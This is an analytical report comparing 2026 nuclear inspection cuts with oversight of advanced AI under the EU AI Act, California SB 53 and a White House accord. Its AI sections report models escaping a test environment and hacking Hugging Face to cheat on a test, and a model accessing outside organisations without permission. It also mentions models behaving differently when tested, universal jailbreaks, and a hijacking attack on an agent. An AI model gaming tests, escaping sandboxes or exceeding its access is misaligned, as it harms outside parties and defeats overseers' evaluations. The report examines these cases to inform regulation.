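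| Area | Before | Proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Checks on indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** | **773** |

Most of the savings come from checking fewer samples and merging procedures. Flood protection will no longer have its own procedure, and inspectors will cover it when they check bad-weather precautions and how equipment is set up. They will spend fewer hours on boric acid corrosion, the kind of damage found at Davis-Besse. They will also check licensees' indicator data during other inspections instead of separately. The staff defended this change by noting that the separate check had produced very few violations, and that very few of those had changed how the NRC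 treated a plant. That is a fair reason to check less often, though licensees may have been careful in their reporting partly because they expected a check.

The commissioners approved the plan with two large changes. The staff had wanted to abolish the regular team inspection of how each licensee finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it but cut it from every two years to every three, and from four inspectors to two. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, puts the inspection at 35 hours a year.

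The other change reduced engineering inspections, in which specialists look for hidden design faults. These had averaged 280 hours a year. The staff proposed a yearly inspection of 175 hours, but the commissioners decided to hold it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, a cut of nearly 80 per cent. Crowell had thought a yearly engineering inspection essential and wanted no further reduction until the NRC had reviewed the results of the new programme. The NRC had introduced the previous programme only in 2023, and the commissioners suspended a planned review of whether it worked.

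Together, these two changes would cut the total by about 42 per cent, to about 1,163 hours. NRC (2026) used the staff's figure of 38 per cent when it announced the decision.

The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a problem in a public inspection report. Inspectors used to record some problems because of what they might have led to. Now a problem must usually have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system unable to work. For example, if a calculation error hides the fact that a pump has 5 per cent spare capacity instead of 20, the problem is minor because the pump still works. The licensee must still correct it, but it will normally appear only in the licensee's own records.

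### Better plants or well-inspected plants

The staff based their case on 25 years of data:

- Accident precursors, which are events or faults that noticeably raised the risk of core damage, fell by about 60 per cent.
- Scrams since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in 2000–2004, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than green have averaged about 70 per cent fewer since 2015 than in 2000–2014, although the NRC also changed some security thresholds.

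Inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent over the same period. The staff attributed the improvement to better maintenance, extra equipment and plant modifications, and argued that oversight should shrink to match. They also had evidence that some inspections found little. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the problem-solving procedure, of which twelve were white, none of them from the team inspection. Ho Nieh, the chairman, said the changes would let the NRC and the industry "focus on what matters most today".

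This is a strong case for moving inspectors away from repetitive work but a weaker one for cutting total hours, because the same figures would appear if inspection had helped to produce the improvement. Licensees fix problems before inspections, so an inspection that finds nothing may still have led to repairs. Crowell also pointed out that inspection hours had not stayed level since 2000. They rose to nearly 2,400 a year in 2007–2012 and then fell. Findings worse than green became much rarer after that peak, which is consistent with inspection having helped. They stayed rare as hours fell by about a sixth, so the NRC may be able to cut some more safely. The history supports a modest cut better than a single cut of 38 per cent.

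The pandemic provides a useful clue. Findings by NRC inspectors dropped to a low in 2020, when the public health emergency disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. Findings that came to light because equipment had actually gone wrong changed less. So the number of problems that inspectors report depends partly on how much inspecting they do, and a fall in that number after 2026 would not show that plants had improved. (The staff recognised this difficulty and gave less weight to green findings in their analysis.)

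The staff acknowledged that without large team inspections the NRC might miss some hidden faults or take longer to notice declining performance. The new programme relies more on resident inspectors, who will take over some of the specialists' work. NRC figures show that seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025. Crowell recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and giving too little attention to operating ones. In their March decision, the commissioners said the agency's resources were shifting from oversight to licensing.

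### Mock attacks run by the licensee

In a force-on-force exercise, mock attackers try to reach equipment whose loss could cause a release of radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides use laser equipment that registers hits. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC has run these exercises since 1991, and after September 2001 it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three. A 2005 law requires the NRC to hold them at least that often and to limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

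NRC staff wanted to run two exercises at each visit, because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) explains that licensees could have written the scenarios, but the NRC would have chosen the targets and routes of attack and approved the result. On 2 April, the commissioners decided to keep one NRC-run exercise, along with an inspection of one run by the licensee, until the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will only observe a single licensee-run exercise. It will also stop calling a plant's defence "effective" or "ineffective", and a failed defence will no longer count as a finding in itself.

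Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that licensees "know their facilities better than we do", so their involvement would make the exercises more realistic. He added the NRC would still choose the target. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC was giving up an independent test that Congress had required after the 2001 attacks.

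Groom's point is true, but a licensee that knows its weak points can avoid them in an exercise as easily as test them. The NRC plans to stop supplying both the mock attack team and the laser equipment, so much depends on who plays the attackers. NEI has promised independent teams. The staff must give the commissioners a transition plan by June 2028, and the plan should specify who hires those teams and who can dismiss them.

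NEI was also due to propose a scoring method that limits how difficult an attack scenario may be. The method follows one that the Department of Energy uses, and NRC staff will evaluate it before deciding whether to endorse it. If they endorse it, the industry will have written the limit on the test's difficulty and will also run the test.

The rest of the security programme also shrinks. The staff estimated that it would need 149 to 170 hours a year, depending on who wrote the attack scenarios, down from 287. Two new procedures replace eight of the old eleven, and cybersecurity inspections happen every three years instead of every two. The staff also plan to use only one outside cybersecurity expert per inspection, and the commissioners want to know whether the NRC could do without contractors from 2029. In June 2026 the agency's Inspector General made nine recommendations to improve the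 effectiveness, consistency and efficiency of these inspections (NRC OIG, 2026).

### What NEI had asked for

NEI had published its own proposals eight months earlier in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). The table compares NEI's main oversight proposals with the two 2026 decisions.

| NEI's proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| End NRC-run mock attacks | Accepted, after the current cycle |
| Cut the 49 baseline inspection procedures by 70 per cent | A smaller cut, with many procedures merged |
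| End team inspections of engineering and problem-solving | Kept both, smaller and every three years |
| Ignore potential effects when deciding whether a problem is minor | Largely accepted |
| Inspect cybersecurity every four years | Every three years |
| End inspections by regional staff | Kept, with fewer hours |
| Abolish white findings | Not adopted |
| Judge findings with licensees' risk assessments, not the NRC's | Not adopted |

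The last proposal would have removed one of the few places where the NRC checks a licensee's risk estimate against a separate model. NEI argued that licensees' models are more detailed and more current. That may well be true, but a licensee has an interest in making its own faults appear less serious.

The similarities don't prove that NEI caused the decisions. The staff read NEI's letters, but Congress had also asked for more efficient inspections in the ADVANCE Act, and Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC might have made many of the same cuts without any contact with the industry. NEI had already pressed to run the mock attacks around 2000 and again in 2014.

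The commissioners' decisions to overrule their staff are more informative. They moved closer to NEI's position than the staff had recommended on mock attacks and engineering inspections, but kept a team inspection of problem-solving that both NEI and the staff wanted to end. This mixed record falls well short of the evidence of intent and effect that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

### What could settle the argument

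The NRC will find it hard to tell from accidents and scrams whether the cuts do harm. Suppose American reactors average 50 scrams a year. Chance alone would move that number by about 7 (√50) in either direction. A 10 per cent rise caused by the cuts would add about 15 scrams over three years, when chance alone could move the total by about 12. Precursors are rarer, so a similar rise in them would be even harder to see. The assessment due in December 2028 could detect a sharp decline in safety but probably not a gradual one.

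The higher threshold for recording problems makes the comparison even harder, because the number of green findings will fall even if nothing changes at the plants. The staff could correct for this by judging a sample of problems under both the old and the new criteria. Crowell asked the staff to name in advance the results that would show the cuts had weakened oversight. The commissioners ordered several reviews and said the NRC could restore inspections if safety declined significantly, but did not include his request in their decision.

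The NRC could have learned more by first introducing the cuts at a randomly chosen half of the plants and comparing them with the rest. It can still send full-size teams, following the old procedures, to a few randomly chosen plants each year and count the serious faults that the smaller programme missed. For each fault, it should record how long the fault had existed and whether the licensee, an inspector or a breakdown revealed it. The critics' main objection would be much weaker if full-size teams kept finding little of importance. If they found older and more serious faults, the NRC would know before one of them caused an accident.

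## AI regulators' reliance on developers: the European Union, California and the White House accord

NRC inspectors can walk through a reactor building and read the owner's records. Governments have much less experience checking the companies that develop advanced AI, and learn most of what they know about a new model from its developer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking.

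The European Union and California had laws on advanced AI by then, and in September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. For each arrangement, the table gives short answers to the four questions asked of the nuclear cases.

| | European Union | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety method? | Independent experts wrote a code, and each developer fills in the details | Each developer | The companies that signed |
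| Whose data goes into it? | Mostly the developer's | The developer's | The developer's |
| Who outside the company checks? | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints | Nobody routinely | An auditor the company hires |
| Who can refuse? | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model | The state can seek fines but cannot block a release | No government body |

### Europe's duty to test

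The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. According to the European Commission, the law presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it.

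*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Like the US regulation on the contents of reactor applications, Article 55 is binding but leaves much unspecified, so someone has to decide which tests reflect the state of the art. AI developers wrote many of the existing tests and can try them on the newest models before anyone else. A test can also become useless within months if new models answer every question correctly. A developer could therefore satisfy the wording of Article 55 with a test that the whole industry carries out poorly, unless someone outside the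 industry knows of a better one.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The EU dealt with this partly through a code of practice, published in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the drafters received over 1,600 written submissions. By comparison, the NRC received one public comment on its draft guide on NEI 18-04.

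The AI Office chose the lead drafters partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests in the matter, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers still contributed a good deal. The drafters wrote that they drew on industry best practice and developers' expertise, and they held separate workshops for the companies. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that these workshops gave developers better access than civil society had. Their complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the drafters changed the code against their own judgement. The drafters could hardly have written usable instructions without asking developers how they test models.

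The larger dependence comes from the work the code leaves to each company. A company that signs the safety chapter must write its own safety framework, run tests and send the AI Office a report on each model. It must consider four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. But the company defines the levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, and it must justify its choice. The nuclear industry took most of the radiation targets in NEI 18-04 from limits the government had already set, but AI developers have no equivalent limits to copy.

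The code also provides for independent evaluators, though a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible in a young field, but it makes the independent check depend on whether enough qualified people work outside the companies.

Legally, the code resembles an industry document that the NRC has endorsed. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show compliance by other means. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026) noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies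 that did not sign could expect more requests for information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories, and Meta declined to sign.

### What the AI Office can demand

Developers had to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers, each stronger than the last:

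1. Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. If a developer offers a commitment to settle concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can also make it legally binding. The NRC could not do this for most of the commitments licensees made under voluntary industry initiatives.

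The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers to follow if dialogue is not enough. This is a sound way for a new regulator to learn, and NRC staff came to know NEI 18-04 the same way. The risk is that the office learns about testing almost entirely from the developers whose tests it will later judge.

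The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of the riskiest models received additional questions about Article 55. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The office had first read documents that the two companies volunteered and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In 2001 the NRC instead accepted FirstEnergy's account of past inspections at Davis-Besse.

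Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. Nuclear law has no such gap, because a company needs permission before it first loads fuel. If an AI model can do serious damage during testing, a regulator whose authority begins at release will be too late to prevent it.

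Asked in September about the OpenAI incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could go further and recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work for a model that customers reach through the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, but it would do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

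Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. In July 2026 the unit with the new powers had 36 people. The NRC has more than 100 resident inspectors, in addition to its regional specialists and reviewers. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for the EU's supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, but a small team that must also write requests, read the answers and hold dialogues will have little time to test models itself.

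### California: a framework the developer must follow

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it.

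The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The company must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model from theft and uses outside assessors. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law leaves almost all decisions about how to do these things to the company.

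A developer's own framework binds it more firmly than a voluntary industry initiative binds a nuclear licensee, because a developer that breaks its framework breaks California law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

However, the developer decides how much to promise. Suppose a company's framework commits it to an outside test for biological risk before every release. Skipping the test would violate the law, but the company could probably avoid a violation by first deleting the promise, publishing the new version within 30 days and giving its reasons. Competitors and journalists can see the change and object, which deters companies from weakening their frameworks but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less at the start.

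California requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as NRC regulations require licensees' information to be complete and accurate.

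No state body is responsible for testing the models. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from an earlier draft of SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the state's own expert group, had recommended "trust but verify", but SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Its whistleblower protections may prove to be its best check. At Hamaoka, the regulator learned of false calculations from an insider after years of formal review had failed to catch them.

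### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Under the accord, the companies should set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The dates in the table come from a White House statement of 3 December, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

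| Layer | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
| An independent committee of the company's board | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

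The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. NEI does similar work for American nuclear licensees, but the NRC reviews its documents, whereas no agency reviews the standards set under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

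Under the timetable, each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards, so the auditor may begin without an agreed measure of what is good enough. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board.

An audit can be useful even when the company pays for it. Outside lawyers appointed by Chubu Electric confirmed the misconduct at Hamaoka, but only after the regulator had exposed it, when the company had little left to protect. The AI companies' auditors will start without a regulator's backing, and their usefulness will depend heavily on whether they can read internal messages and test records as well as finished reports. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began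 hacking outside systems. An auditor who saw only the final safety report might never learn of such warnings.

Peer pressure and insurance premiums back up the ratings issued by INPO, the US nuclear industry's own inspection body. The accord has no comparable consequences for developers that do badly in an audit.

A government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter in October. It also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force can embarrass a company that misses a deadline, but the accord created no new legal requirement for it to enforce.

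Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice-chairs and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law so that they can agree on limits to AI development. His suspicion recalls Stigler's theory that established companies use regulation against their rivals. An agreement among the leading developers could slow a dangerous race, but it could also keep newcomers out, and its text might look the same in either case.

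### What government testers can check

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. Both started as AI safety institutes and were renamed in 2025. Their governments set them up without the legal power to demand access to a model, so they rely on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

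With ordinary access, testers can measure how well a model plans a cyberattack or answers dangerous questions about biology, and they can try to defeat its safeguards. The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for many harmful requests, in every system it tested. This is good evidence that people outside the companies can find serious faults.

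Regulators need a developer's help to learn which data it used in training, whether it has a more capable model that it has not announced, and how its own staff use that model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so regulators can test one without the developer's help. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way, running the downloaded weights on its own computers without an access agreement, but it did not have DeepSeek's training records.

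In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of AI models before release. Developers can give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, but the agencies have no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order, which put mandatory duties on developers, 17 months earlier, PPC Land noted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the arrangement.

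At the time, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners such as technology companies and banks, and had just added 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Holding back a dangerous model is prudent, but it also lets the developer choose who can criticise the model. A government tester may be one of the few outsiders who have access and no commercial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

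### One evaluation, part by part

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an unusually open evaluation. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model.

| Part of the evaluation | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The models, including versions with some protections switched off | OpenAI |
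| Prototype safeguards, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors users' requests | OpenAI |
| The internal policy on which answers count as violations | OpenAI |
| The attacks | The government testers |
| The repairs | OpenAI |

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in the agent. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI's testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards.

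The testers here did better than the engineer who repeated the NRC's Indian Point calculation with the same program and assumptions. They used their own methods and showed that the developer's engineers were wrong about a specific point. They also needed the developer's inside information to do this so well. For instance, a version of the system with the protections switched off lets testers examine one layer of defence at a time instead of guessing which layer stopped them.

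The third row is the weak part. The British institute could show that a safeguard let through answers that OpenAI's policy forbade, but not whether the policy forbids enough. OpenAI also chose to take part, so the exercise is poor evidence of what a government tester could obtain from a company with something to hide.

### Arguments from nuclear regulation

Several researchers have tried to adapt nuclear methods to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version of the calculation at the centre of NEI 18-04. Assessors would systematically examine a model's capabilities and the things it can act on, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They would record their assumptions so that others could dispute them.

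Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) are more cautious about such estimates in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They think companies should define how much risk is acceptable, as nuclear regulators do, and use that to decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further protection. But they recommend that companies base actual decisions mainly on the capabilities, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably.

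For example, an assessor might estimate the yearly chance that a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon by multiplying the chance that someone tries, the chance that the model's help is decisive and the chance that the attack then succeeds. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of 10, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. For the pipe and valve in the earlier reactor example, assessors at least have failure records from similar parts in other plants. For now, the recommendation to rely on capabilities seems right, and the fuller risk assessment is more useful for finding overlooked hazards than for producing a number.

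More fundamentally, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public, whereas early nuclear risk analysis helped establish limits that society accepted. The nuclear record partly supports this argument, because NEI took most of its limits from public bodies, while the European code and SB 53 leave the equivalent limits to developers. Public bodies could set some of these limits now, even with poor estimates, because engineers cannot decide how many deaths to tolerate by learning more about the model.

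In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems from other industries. They concluded that governments should carry out the most sensitive model audits themselves, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings, and could leave routine tests and audits of company governance to private firms under public supervision. They thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety. The EU's unit has 36, and the White House accord gives even the sensitive work to private auditors.

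### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The interviews help show where to look for capture, but they record experts' impressions and do not prove it.

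In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that if governments wait for strong evidence of harm before regulating, companies that control the evidence gain from not producing it. They therefore want early rules meant to generate evidence, such as duties to document risks and give outsiders access. TEPCO's delay in calculating and disclosing its highest tsunami estimate fits this argument, because a regulator that had required the calculation in 2002 would have had an estimate to act on.

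### Where AI differs from a reactor

Testing is the area in which AI regulators have the greatest advantage. Nobody can run a thousand copies of a reactor until some of them melt, but a tester can run a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs

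3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 trials

with no failures. To show from experience alone that reactors suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, the 95 American reactors would have to run for about 316 years without an accident. Nuclear regulators must rely on calculation for such events, while an AI regulator with access to the model can often just look.

The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use, and they may not. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, so their score would have been a poor measure of their ability. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Hostile users, moreover, don't choose requests at random. If one request in a million defeats a safeguard, attackers will search for it, and once one of them publishes it, anyone can use it on every copy of the model. A shared flaw can therefore make all the copies fail together, as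 a flood can disable both of a nuclear plant's emergency generators.

AI also lacks an agreed account of how failures happen. Engineers could explain the damage at Davis-Besse from corrosion tests they had already done. Nobody can yet explain in a similar way why a model behaves well in thousands of trials and then breaks out of its test environment. This gap limits developers' expertise as well as regulators'. AI developers did not foresee what their models would do in the summer of 2026, so the case for relying on them is weaker than it is for nuclear licensees.

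The speed of AI development makes the regulator's job harder. The NRC and NEI worked on one method for about three years, and even the accelerated American schedule allows 18 months to license a reactor. The voluntary federal review of an AI model lasts up to 30 days, and the developer may replace the model within the year. A regulator that had to approve a fixed method for each generation would always be late. A regulator could keep up more easily by maintaining its own private tests and running them on every new version, since writing the tests takes most of the effort.

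AI's operating record is short, but it is growing faster than the nuclear record did. A model with a million users produces more operating experience in a day than a reactor fleet does in decades, and almost all records of it are on the developer's computers. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents. Outsiders cannot tell from such disclosures how many similar events the companies missed or chose not to count.

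Only a few companies develop the most advanced models. If the EU's 36 staff dealt only with the accord's six signatories, there would be six staff for each company, while the NRC stations as few as two resident inspectors at a plant. A small staff could therefore supervise the developers closely. But these companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology, so a regulator has few places to recruit from, and experts who criticise one developer may struggle to find work at another.
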